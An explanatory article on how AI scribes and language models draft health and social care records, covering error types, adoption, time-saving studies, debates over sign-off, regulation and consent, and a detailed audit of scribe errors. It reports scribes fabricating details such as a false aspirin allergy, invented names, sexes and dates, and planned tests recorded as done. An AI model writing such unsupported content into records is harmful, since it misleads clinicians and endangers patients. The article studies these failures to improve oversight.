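# Failures of language models in the paperwork of health and social care, and what catches them

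## How a care conversation becomes an AI-written record

Health and social care services keep a written file, called the care record, on every person they look after. It holds visit notes, assessments, letters and care plans, and staff who have never met the person use it to decide what happens next. Writing it takes a lot of time. In a British Association of Social Workers survey of 350 social workers, respondents spent an average of 29 of their 45 weekly hours at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with the people they support, according to Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025).

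Many doctors, nurses and social workers now use a large language model to write the first draft of their paperwork. A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from huge quantities of text. The best-known product is the AI scribe, which records or receives a conversation and drafts the official note from it. Suppliers also call it an ambient scribe, ambient voice technology or AI transcription. The professional reads the draft, corrects it and accepts it into the care record, a step known as sign-off. The tools have spread faster than knowledge about them. In November 2026, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a guide for NHS organisations from Health Innovation West Midlands, still described their impact on cost and safety as "not well understood".

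### One home visit, step by step

In an invented example, a social worker visits Mrs Ellis, who is 82 and fell in her bathroom last month, to assess what help she needs at home. Mrs Ellis is the service user, the person receiving care; in a surgery or hospital she would be called the patient. Her daughter sits in. The worker asks permission to record and starts the app on a council device.

The route from conversation to record is much the same everywhere. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides it into five stages: capture, speech recognition, drafting, review and entry into the record. *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's published account of the AI scribe in its adult social care teams, describes the same sequence.

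A microphone picks up only sound. If a client winces as she stands, or glances at her daughter before answering a question about money, the tool has no record of it unless somebody mentions it aloud. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, asked whether notes of meetings between professionals and their clients or patients, across public services, would be reduced to what people said and lose body language, silence and movement. The worker can type these details in afterwards if she remembers to. The microphone can also pick up unwanted sound, such as a radio or a conversation in the next room. Recording may also change the conversation, since O'Kane and colleagues report that some patients said they would censor what they told a clinician with such a tool running.

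**Speech recognition.** A second program turns the audio into a transcript and labels who said what. Researchers usually score it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken. Professional human transcribers have an error rate of about 6%, and the best systems now do better on some material. But this measure counts every error equally, however serious. In one test on dictated orthodontic records, which O'Kane and colleagues describe, a system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also often drop short sounds such as "mm-hm", which are sometimes a person's whole answer. Wrong speaker labels can attribute a daughter's opinion to her mother. Newcastle City Council quotes its supplier's figure of 98% transcription accuracy. If that means 98% of words are correct, the transcript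 of a 5,000-word visit would have about 100 errors. Most would be harmless, but the error rate would be higher for some groups of speakers than for others.

The language model then drafts the record, cutting perhaps forty minutes of talk to a page. Transcription only has to be faithful to the words, but drafting also involves choosing what to keep and how to word it. The draft may omit a remark about tablets because it was made in passing while the kettle was boiling, or present a tentative plan as a firm one. Some products also give the model parts of the existing record as background, so the draft can mix what Mrs Ellis said today with what somebody wrote last year.

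The draft usually has to fit a template with set headings. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that dozens of English councils are piloting tools that summarise assessment meetings into standard templates. Headings help the next reader find things, but they also affect what the model writes. It may leave out a fact that has no obvious heading, or fill in a heading for which it has no facts. There is some evidence that templates lead to omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found a cluster of notes that left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud. These notes all came from one product, and the omissions occurred with both of the note templates the team tried. The team attributed them to the product's note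 format.

Newcastle City Council tells practitioners to check the transcript and amend the draft before it goes any further, and holds them responsible for the content. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes errors harder to catch, and fluent prose encourages it. Omissions are harder to notice than invented sentences because the worker has to remember what is missing from the visit.

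**Entry into the record.** In Newcastle, staff copy the finished text into Eclipse, the council's case management system. They can paste it into the wrong person's file, and where software fills in coded fields, it can pick the wrong code. Newcastle's supplier keeps recordings and transcripts for at most 120 days, and O'Kane and colleagues note a preference for automatic deletion where appropriate. There are good privacy reasons for deletion, but after a few months nobody can compare Mrs Ellis's note with what she said.

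### Why the model fills a gap

Fox and colleagues found that AI scribes made up missing details. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy that nobody had mentioned. A human note-taker would probably have left a blank or written "name unclear". Other notes assigned the patient a sex that the conversation never gave.

Part of the explanation is how developers train and test language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a vast amount of text. The model can learn to tell right from wrong when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but not when they follow none, as with strangers' birthdays. It still learns how birthdays are written. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once,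 the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage.

Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly scores a tenth of a point on average by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know. Developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings steer later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

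Neither paper is about care notes, so applying the argument to them is an inference, though it seems a fair one. An empty heading in a template is a lot like an exam question, and most finished notes that a model could learn from have something under every heading. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes correctly flagged an unknown, so their examples show that gap-filling happens but not how common it is.

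Designers can also change this. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had two models write notes from synthetic consultations. The larger one, GPT-4.1, scored higher for completeness, partly because it explicitly marked information missing from the transcript. A research system in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) goes further by asking the clinician about the most important missing fact. Its instructions forbid it to invent drug or test names and allow it to ask nothing if the draft is already adequate.

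### Four kinds of error

Auditors of AI scribes commonly sort mistakes into omissions, additions (fabrications), wrong output (altered facts), and irrelevant or misplaced text. Fox and colleagues also used this scheme. Mrs Ellis's visit could produce all four kinds of mistake.

| Error | Definition | What happened at the visit | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A fact established in the conversation or source file that the draft fails to record | Mrs Ellis says she has stopped taking her water tablets | Nothing about the tablets |
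| Fabrication | A statement that nothing in the source supports, often called a hallucination | Nobody mentions sleep | "Sleeps well" |
| Altered fact | Something in the source that the draft records wrongly | The worker says she will ask about a grab rail | "Referral for grab rail made" |
| Misplaced text | A correct statement in a part of the document where it misleads or goes unseen | Mrs Ellis says latex gloves bring her out in a rash | The rash appears under "Family and social history", and "Risks for care staff" is empty |

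Types of error can be hard to tell apart. Two of the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested included a physical examination section in their notes of telephone consultations. The symptoms in it came from the patient, so it looks like misplaced text, but no examination took place, and the team counted it as an addition. Other researchers use different categories. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn babies leaving intensive care, used only omission, unsupported assertion and contradiction, with no separate category for a correct fact under the wrong heading.

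### Conversations, files and letters

An AI scribe drafts from a conversation. Other tools, and increasingly the same ones, draft from the existing file, producing documents such as a hospital discharge summary or a digest of ten years of case notes. That file survives, so in principle anyone can check the summary against it. The newborn study scored each summary against the whole chart, including medication logs, nursing notes, ventilator records and daily progress notes. But the file may be very long, and it may already contain mistakes, which a summary can copy faithfully.

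Letters and messages differ from notes because the reader is often the service user. A note can say "HTN, cont. meds", but a letter to Mrs Ellis has to explain that her blood pressure is high and that she should keep taking her tablets. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of plain-language documents for people with cancer, points out that such texts need some additions, and that a reviewer who marks every addition as a hallucination will reject safe drafts. However, it can be hard to tell a helpful explanation from invented advice, especially for the recipient.

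Family doctors already use AI scribes for more than notes. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) asked GPs to describe how they used them. Of the current users who answered, 86% mentioned documentation and support during the consultation, and 28% mentioned letters, referrals or messages. Nine percent described help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses, which goes beyond the products' intended use.

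### Who uses the tools now

The best figures come from general practice, but they disagree. A survey of 598 UK GPs by Derksen and colleagues, published in May 2026, found that 40% used an AI scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations, and another 23% had used one and stopped. In August 2025, *Ambient AI in primary care* had put current use at 14% of 1,003 GPs. Men were overrepresented in the 2026 sample and were more likely to use scribes, but weighting the answers changed the result only to 43%. Growth in use between the two surveys, or differences in how they found respondents, may explain more of the gap. People sometimes also quote the RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, but its figure, from 2,108 GPs in 2025, covers AI of any sort.

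CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reporting research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, says that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through Accurx, a messaging and records platform, though this doesn't show how many use it.

Public figures for hospitals cover contracts and rollouts, and give little indication of how many notes AI has drafted. *AI Voice Scribes Enter NHS Wards at Scale* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Leicester trust is giving AI scribes to thousands of clinicians after a pilot that saved eight minutes a consultation. NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole supplier, according to *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026). The largest figure, from *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026), is for a general office assistant. Copilot can transcribe a meeting, but the figure is not a count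 of AI scribes.

CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute counted 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. That fits LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), which said that more than half of England's councils used language models to support social workers. Parker cites an estimate that about a third of social workers used generative AI tools that can transcribe. A council can count as a user whether it runs one small pilot or a project like Newcastle's, which allows for up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversation a year. There seems to be no published adoption figure for care homes and home care agencies, although their staff write daily notes about people who often cannot check them.

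### How a paperwork error becomes a care error

Suppose the worker signs off Mrs Ellis's note with "Referral for grab rail made" still in it, although nobody has made the referral. The duty worker who opens the file a month later sees the job recorded as done and has no reason to ring the occupational therapist, so there is no rail when Mrs Ellis next gets out of the bath. No one after the first worker was careless, because staff are supposed to be able to rely on the record.

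In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues audited, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies and the answer was inaudible. The AI-written note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from somebody having a heart attack. The consultation was a test with no real patient, but Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) reports that patients had told their local Healthwatch, the public's watchdog on care services, that scribes were putting errors in their medical records.

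Omissions are harder to notice. If the note leaves out that Mrs Ellis has stopped taking her water tablets, a nurse who later finds her ankles swollen may suspect that the dose is too low, and will see nothing in the file to suggest that Mrs Ellis isn't taking them.

Copying makes an error harder to correct. One recording can produce a note, a referral and a letter to the patient, and a reader who finds the same statement in all three may take that as confirmation, even though all three come from one faulty draft. O'Kane and colleagues observe that if scribes make records longer, services may use language models to summarise them, which gives details another chance to be lost or changed. By then the grab rail referral would already be in Mrs Ellis's file, so anyone who checked the new summary against the file would find that the two agreed.

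## Three views on what makes these tools safe

The false grab rail referral stayed in Mrs Ellis's file because the social worker who signed the note missed it. People who buy, use and study these tools disagree about what should have stopped it. Some think it is enough for a trained professional to edit every note and take responsibility for it. Others say this check fails too easily to be relied on alone, and want independent testing, audit and regulation as well. A third group thinks AI should not draft some records at all, or should draft them only when the service user has freely agreed. Some people hold more than one of these views.

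### A professional who owns every note

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, made the case for using an AI scribe at a 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* His children's services staff were working nine hours a week beyond their paid hours and spending about a third of their time on administration. He considered hiring more administrators, but could only have paid for them by cutting frontline posts. Instead he piloted Magic Notes, the scribe that Newcastle also uses, in the team that protects adults at risk. According to staff reports and council data, it saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council has since trained 1,100 staff and lets them decide whether to use it, and about 300 use it regularly.

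Morgan likens Magic Notes to a Dictaphone and a typist. He insists that "every single note must be edited" and that the worker who edits a note owns it. The tool can't write to the council's case system, and he says he would refuse to use it if it could, because a person has to take responsibility for what goes in. He accepts that a worker may sometimes have to rewrite a draft completely and save no time.

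His best argument comes from his own case notes, which were long and detailed when he was newly qualified but became shorter and less informative as he gained experience and had less time. If that is typical, the fair comparison for an AI draft is the note a busy worker would actually have written, which may leave out a great deal.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who writes on AI in health care, adds that refusing the tools carries risks too. Ontario's Auditor General had just published test results in which most of the AI scribes approved for the province's doctors recorded the wrong drug. Falk replied, in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), that the tests dated from 2024 and that newer systems are better, though he thought the tools probably still made things up. But "every serious deployment assumes clinician review", he said, and 28% of Canadian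 physicians already use AI scribes. He thinks the choice is to govern that use or "push clinicians back into unmanaged grey usage with consumer tools". Researchers have found something similar in British social care, where social workers have picked up transcription tools outside any official pilot.

Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for government procurement, gave a simpler defence. He said that "doctors make any final decisions on prescribing medications" and that the tools save them about five hours a week, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. His defence is weaker than Morgan's because the doctor may be relying on an earlier note that names the wrong drug.

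Morgan calls quality assurance by first-line managers "absolutely essential" in addition to the worker's signature. He also gave the supplier 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good case notes so that the council's template would follow them. His version of the view is easier to defend than Crawford's, but it takes more staff time.

### What the time and burnout studies found

The measured savings in staff time are much smaller than a day a week. Services might reasonably accept some risk for a saving that large, but Morgan's figure comes from a pilot with no comparison group, in a team with many vacancies. His council plans to repeat its original time study after a full year of use.

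The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems. It compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who received an AI scribe and those who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 10% less. Even a doctor with 40 scheduled patient hours a week would save only 80 minutes. Total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as answering patients' messages or checking notes for accuracy. Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes, but only about a third of adopters used it that much.

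Most of these clinicians had chosen to adopt the tool, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual methods for two months. Writing time fell by 41 seconds a note in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The team estimated Nabla's advantage over the control group at 9.5% and found no significant time saving for DAX. Doctors used each tool in only about a third of their visits, which probably reduced the average time saved.

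The trial's burnout results are more encouraging. Doctors with either tool improved by almost three points more than the control group on a scale from 10 to 50, even though DAX had saved them no measurable time. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring than composing one, or it helps not to type while a patient is talking. But the doctors rated themselves and knew whether they had a scribe. According to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, they had also come forward through leaders' referrals and departmental emails, so they may have been keener on the tools than most doctors.

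They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild patient safety event. John Mafi, the trial's senior author, concluded that the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

A second randomised trial supports the same conclusion. It enrolled 66 doctors and other practitioners in three waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that work exhaustion fell and documentation took about 22 minutes less a day. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

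The most striking burnout figure has weaker support. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compared clinicians before and after 30 days of use, and found that the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* notes that several of the researchers had ties to Abridge, which sells an AI scribe. Another pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found no significant change in burnout. Most users in that pilot thought the scribe saved them hours a week outside clinic, while software logs showed an average of 13.6 minutes a day less spent on notes. The two figures do not cover quite the same people or hours, but the gap is large enough to be a reason for care with savings that staff report themselves.

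Simulations can overstate the tools' benefits even more. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69% cut in documentation time in staged primary care consultations, about seven times the cut that Rotenstein and colleagues measured in real clinics. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time saved as low-certainty. Its burnout estimates vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find no benefit.

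AI scribes probably save doctors some minutes a day and may ease their strain. *Digital morphine* (Segal, Allen and colleagues, 2026) calls them "symptomatic relief for a broken system", which seems about right if staff feel better while their workload hardly changes. These studies measured clinicians, mostly in the United States, and the findings may not apply to social workers, who often write longer assessments and report widely varying time savings.

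### Testing, audit and regulation behind the signature

Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, spoke at the same webinar as Morgan and agreed that the tools help many social workers. But his team, which interviewed mostly social workers, found "very little consensus as to what a meaningful human in the loop means". Some went through each draft line by line and saved no time, while others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it in. The care record shows the same sign-off in both cases.

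In *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (2026), Andrew Cullen of the University of Melbourne argues that if clinicians verify every note meticulously, the productivity gains "likely evaporate", and if they don't, unreliable data will flood the health system. He may overstate the dilemma, since a doctor could check doses and diagnoses closely and skim the rest. Still, the trial figures suggest that there is little time for extra checking. Nabla's advantage over the control group averaged 23 seconds a note. If all of that came from the 30% or so of visits in which doctors used it, each AI draft saved a little over a minute, and one or two more minutes of checking would wipe out the gain.

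Shelley Spence, Ontario's Auditor General, wants the software to require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Doctors in the province did not have to do this, and she recommended making the confirmation, known as attestation, compulsory. She also criticised the province for giving accuracy a low weight when it chose suppliers. When Spence noticed an AI scribe running at her own appointment, she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards, which most patients wouldn't know to do.

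Councils tend to evaluate these tools by how much time they save, because they bought them to save time, and the poorest councils may not be able to evaluate them at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants government to extend its pilots and measure more than efficiency, and to set up a national centre for evidence on AI in public services. It also wants councils to list their tools on a public register, and regulators to help write standard guidance for statutory work, the work the law requires councils to do.

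Supporters of regulation also think the present arrangement is unfair to staff. Bruff asked whether social workers should answer for "decisions that are actually being made in Silicon Valley". An insurer told a GP interviewed for *Off the Record* (2026), a report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, that an AI scribe's mistake would be "no defence for you". None of the Australian-based suppliers that the group reviewed disclosed which AI models they used, so doctors are liable for a product they have little means of judging. In *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (2026), the group objects to doctors "marking the homework of an AI bot" and says the companies should take responsibility for quality.

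That can only be part of the answer. A supplier can test its product on thousands of recordings, but only somebody who was in Mrs Ellis's bathroom knows that the worker pointed at the wall and never rang anyone. Falk's complaint about out-of-date tests also applies, because suppliers change their models often and an approval based on one version may be weak evidence about the next. That seems a good reason to repeat the tests, though somebody has to pay for them.

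### Records AI should not draft, or only with consent

Reviewers and auditors who compare a draft with what people said cannot recover what a patient held back because an AI scribe was in use. This is the most distinctive argument for keeping AI scribes out of some conversations, and a review by Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell, published in September 2026, gives it some support. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, patients may be reluctant to mention drug use, domestic abuse or mental health problems when they know that AI is processing the conversation. The drafts also tend to emphasise clinical facts over the patient's own account of being ill. Seuren sees "real risks that the patients' stories are lost", and expects people who are already marginalised to be affected most.

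The review also treats writing a note as part of a clinician's thinking. Writing one makes the clinician decide what mattered in the visit and what might explain it. Clinicians who hand over that work have reported not recognising their own notes or not remembering the patient at the next appointment. If this is common, it also weakens sign-off, because clinicians need to remember the visit to notice what the note leaves out.

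The evidence is thin, however. Only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical studies, and its account of the risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, as epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) points out. Seuren and his co-authors call for better design and more research, but not for a ban. Epocrates, a medical reference service, advises clinicians to offer to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics and write those parts themselves.

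Digital Rights Watch concentrates on consent. Its report found that Australian clinics usually handle consent with a casual question or a sign, and that fewer than 7% of the medical providers using AI scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies. Some patients have lost access to care after refusing, including people seeking a first appointment with a Melbourne psychiatrist. The group wants enforceable consent rules, a right to refuse without losing care, and regulation of the tools as medical devices. The Consumers Health Forum of Australia, a patients' organisation, has asked for minimum standards on how GPs obtain and record consent, according to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*. A right to refuse might have little effect on services, since fewer than 10% of patients declined in the UCLA trial.

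In social care, some councils already ban the tools in statutory work, according to Bruff, and some police forces ban them from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Adult social workers told his team they would not record someone with paranoia or schizophrenia because it would distress the person. Yet Morgan chose his adult protection team for the pilot partly because its work was statutory and complex. He wanted to help the staff under the most pressure. A rule that excluded such cases would leave the most overstretched staff to write the hardest records unaided.

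Consent is also harder to obtain there. On home visits, Morgan's staff let families choose whether to use the tool and will switch it off partway through if asked. At planning meetings in council offices, they tell people that it is running, because the council relies on its public duties as the legal basis. Morgan said that the people who refuse are parents or carers, and that children may go along with recording because of the imbalance of power. A low refusal rate among children is therefore weak evidence that they are content.

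Most carers seem to want conditions on these tools rather than a ban. Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar about an experiment in which English carers read about a needs assessment. In different versions, the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Leaving out any mention of a check lowered ratings on almost every measure. With the check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating people as more than a case. Most of those who commented would accept the tools with proper consent and human review, while a minority, many of them older, opposed them in social care altogether. The participants were carers on an online panel judging an imagined case, and people going through an assessment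 themselves might feel differently.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. Somebody may reasonably object to being recorded during their worst week, however accurate the tool is. Much of the rest depends on facts, starting with how often the drafts contain errors and how serious those errors are. The doctors in the UCLA trial said errors occurred "occasionally", but they could only report the ones they had noticed. If dangerous errors are very rare, careful sign-off may be enough, and the case for costly regulation weakens.

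AI error rates also need to be compared with those of staff working without AI. Morgan believes his council's records have become fuller and more accurate, but MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports a study in which people wrote better notes than AI did. Both could be true if study participants take more care than staff at the end of a long shift.

The case for sign-off depends most on the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find and correct. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they were confident in their own checking but worried about their colleagues', and they can't all be right. If the catch rate is low, telling people to be vigilant will not be enough, and a compulsory tick-box may record only that they clicked it.

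A second model, called an LLM judge, might do part of the checking by comparing the draft with its source. If it can reliably find omissions and invented facts, staff could concentrate on the passages it flags, which would ease Cullen's dilemma. But a judge that misses the same errors as the first model would mostly give staff false reassurance.

Average accuracy can also hide harm to particular people. Speech recognition can work less well for people with strong accents or speech impairments, and some of them would also struggle to read their own record and dispute it. A tool could pass a general accuracy test and still be unsafe for a man whose speech is slurred after a stroke. That would be a reason to restrict its use with him, even if it worked well for most of the people his social worker visits.

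## Errors in notes drafted from recorded conversations

The most detailed public count of mistakes by AI scribes is the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues. Of its 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one error that still stood after a determined attempt to explain it away. Leaving out names, sexes and dates that the scribes made up lowers the share to 24.8%. Every consultation was either a recorded mock consultation or scripted, and the scribes had no patient record to draw on, so neither figure is the error rate of a working clinic. The audit is more useful as a guide to the kinds of mistake these tools make.

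### How the census worked

Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians talking to actors playing general practice patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scripts written by the team. In 30 of the scripts, the team deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. Errors appeared in 18.3% of the notes from those scripts, compared with 43.4% of the notes from the UK recordings, so the planted details don't explain the high headline rate. None of the material comes from social care or hospital wards, and all of it is in English.

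Two of the scribes processed replayed audio. The third received written transcripts, so its errors can't have come from its own speech recognition. It produced two notes from each transcript, in different templates. Errors appeared in 21.3% of its notes, against 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two scribes, but its task was probably easier, and Fox and colleagues refuse to rank the products.

To find the errors, the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 go through every note twelve times, looking for one kind of mistake on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude and a model from OpenAI then separately compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend what the scribe had written. A third model settled disagreements.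 This left 618 findings. Several passes could report the same mistake, so the team also estimated the number of separate errors, at about 265, though a cruder way of grouping the findings gives 352 to 529.

A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But the team had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine too. Either the models were stricter than doctors would be, or people asked to check a flagged error tend to agree with the flag. In a subsample, a more lenient instruction raised the share of notes found to have an error from 28% to 97%.

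Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published every finding with its evidence from the transcript, which lets anyone check their judgement, but withheld the notes because some suppliers' terms restrict republication.

### Which errors were most common

Altered facts made up 33.5% of the findings, fabrications 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%. The team's method could not classify the rest.

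Other audits have found that omissions make up a much larger share of errors. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight staged consultations to seven commercial scribes. Of the errors they found, 83.8% were omissions, 8.3% were altered facts and 7.8% were fabrications. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, cites three more audits in which omissions account for 54% to 86.3% of errors.

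Much of the gap probably comes from how Fox and colleagues counted errors. It is much harder to show that a note should have mentioned something than to show that a dose is wrong. Their reviewing models rejected about 94% of the proposed omissions, against 75% of the proposed fabrications. They also did not count an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. The census is therefore a poor guide to how often scribes leave things out, and a better one to what they get wrong or make up.

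Draper and colleagues also asked four doctors to rate the seriousness of each error. About 19% of fabrications and 18% of altered facts scored an average of four or more on a five-point scale, compared with 5% of omissions. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors. In the census, 476 of the 617 graded findings were "critical", meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The earlier filters had already removed most of the trivial errors, so these figures don't show that most scribe errors are critical.

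Fox and colleagues sorted most of their findings into 17 patterns. The table gives nine of them, including the six largest.

| Pattern | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribes affected, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | 3 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | 3 |
| Stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | 1 |
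| Invented calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Physical examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | not given | 11 | 3 |
| False denial of swelling or redness | 16 | not given | 4 | 2 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Urgent warning reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | not given | 4 | 3 |

The number of consultations affected shows how widespread a problem is better than the number of findings does. All 11 findings about a retracted treatment come from one conversation, so they show that the mistake can happen but are almost no evidence of how often it does.

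### Allergies and medicines

Some notes left out essential information about allergies or medicines. One recorded a prescription with no allergy status, although the doctor had asked and the patient had answered. Other notes gave the wrong medicine or dose. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded a dose of one tablet. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen that the patient took for period pain. Elsewhere, Cetraben, a cream for dry skin, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

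Both drug swaps came from a scribe that worked from audio, and Cetraben and cetirizine sound alike. The speech recogniser may have garbled an unusual word, and the language model may then have replaced it with a plausible drug name. The halved dose was probably caused by shortening the instruction instead. The instruction gave a tablet strength, a number of tablets and a frequency, and the note left out one of the three.

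*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors even when the scribe could watch video as well as listen. In simulated medication histories, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or about 2%. It confused one combined medicine with another that shared an ingredient, and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Only 10 of the 46 errors were omissions. An error rate of 2% per detail matters because somebody who takes ten medicines, each with a name, strength and dose, has at least thirty details to get right.

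Staff report the same problem in live use. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe fabricate something. Their examples included drug allergies, medicines, weights and blood pressures, as well as living arrangements, which would matter a great deal in a social care assessment. Only a fifth of those who had seen fabrications called them frequent. The 47% is a share of staff, so it can't be compared with the census's share of notes. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (2026) reports that junior doctors who tried a scribe in a simulation also noticed misspelt medicines and wrong doses.

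### One inaudible answer, step by step

In the chest pain consultation that produced the false aspirin allergy, the recording contained the doctor's question about allergies but no audible answer. An accurate entry would have been something like "asked about allergies, answer unclear, please confirm". Writing "no known allergies" or naming any drug would have been a guess. Fox and colleagues don't explain why the scribe wrote aspirin. It may have been a likely word to fill the gap because it comes up often in medical writing about chest pain and is a well-known cause of allergic reactions.

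In a real consultation, the doctor signing the note would have taken part in the conversation and probably heard the answer, so she could correct the allergy line in seconds if she read it. But she would be more likely to notice a blank than a wrong entry, because the line looks complete and a specific drug allergy is the sort of detail a careful colleague would write down.

If she misses it, the allergy goes into the record as fact. Many record systems will then show a warning whenever somebody tries to prescribe aspirin. Suppose the pain returns that night and an ambulance crew suspects a heart attack. They would normally give aspirin straight away, because it makes the blood less likely to clot. With an allergy on file, they may hold it back or lose time trying to find out what reaction the patient had, and the patient may be too ill to tell them there was none.

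The opposite guess could be just as dangerous. If the patient had mumbled that aspirin makes their throat swell, a doctor relying on a note that records "no known allergies" could prescribe it. A model that guessed better would make these errors rarer but wouldn't eliminate them, so the software needs to leave a visible gap for the doctor to fill.

### Invented names, sexes and dates

The scribes also made up missing details about patients' identities. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Clinical notes usually open with the patient's age and sex, which probably leads a model to supply both.

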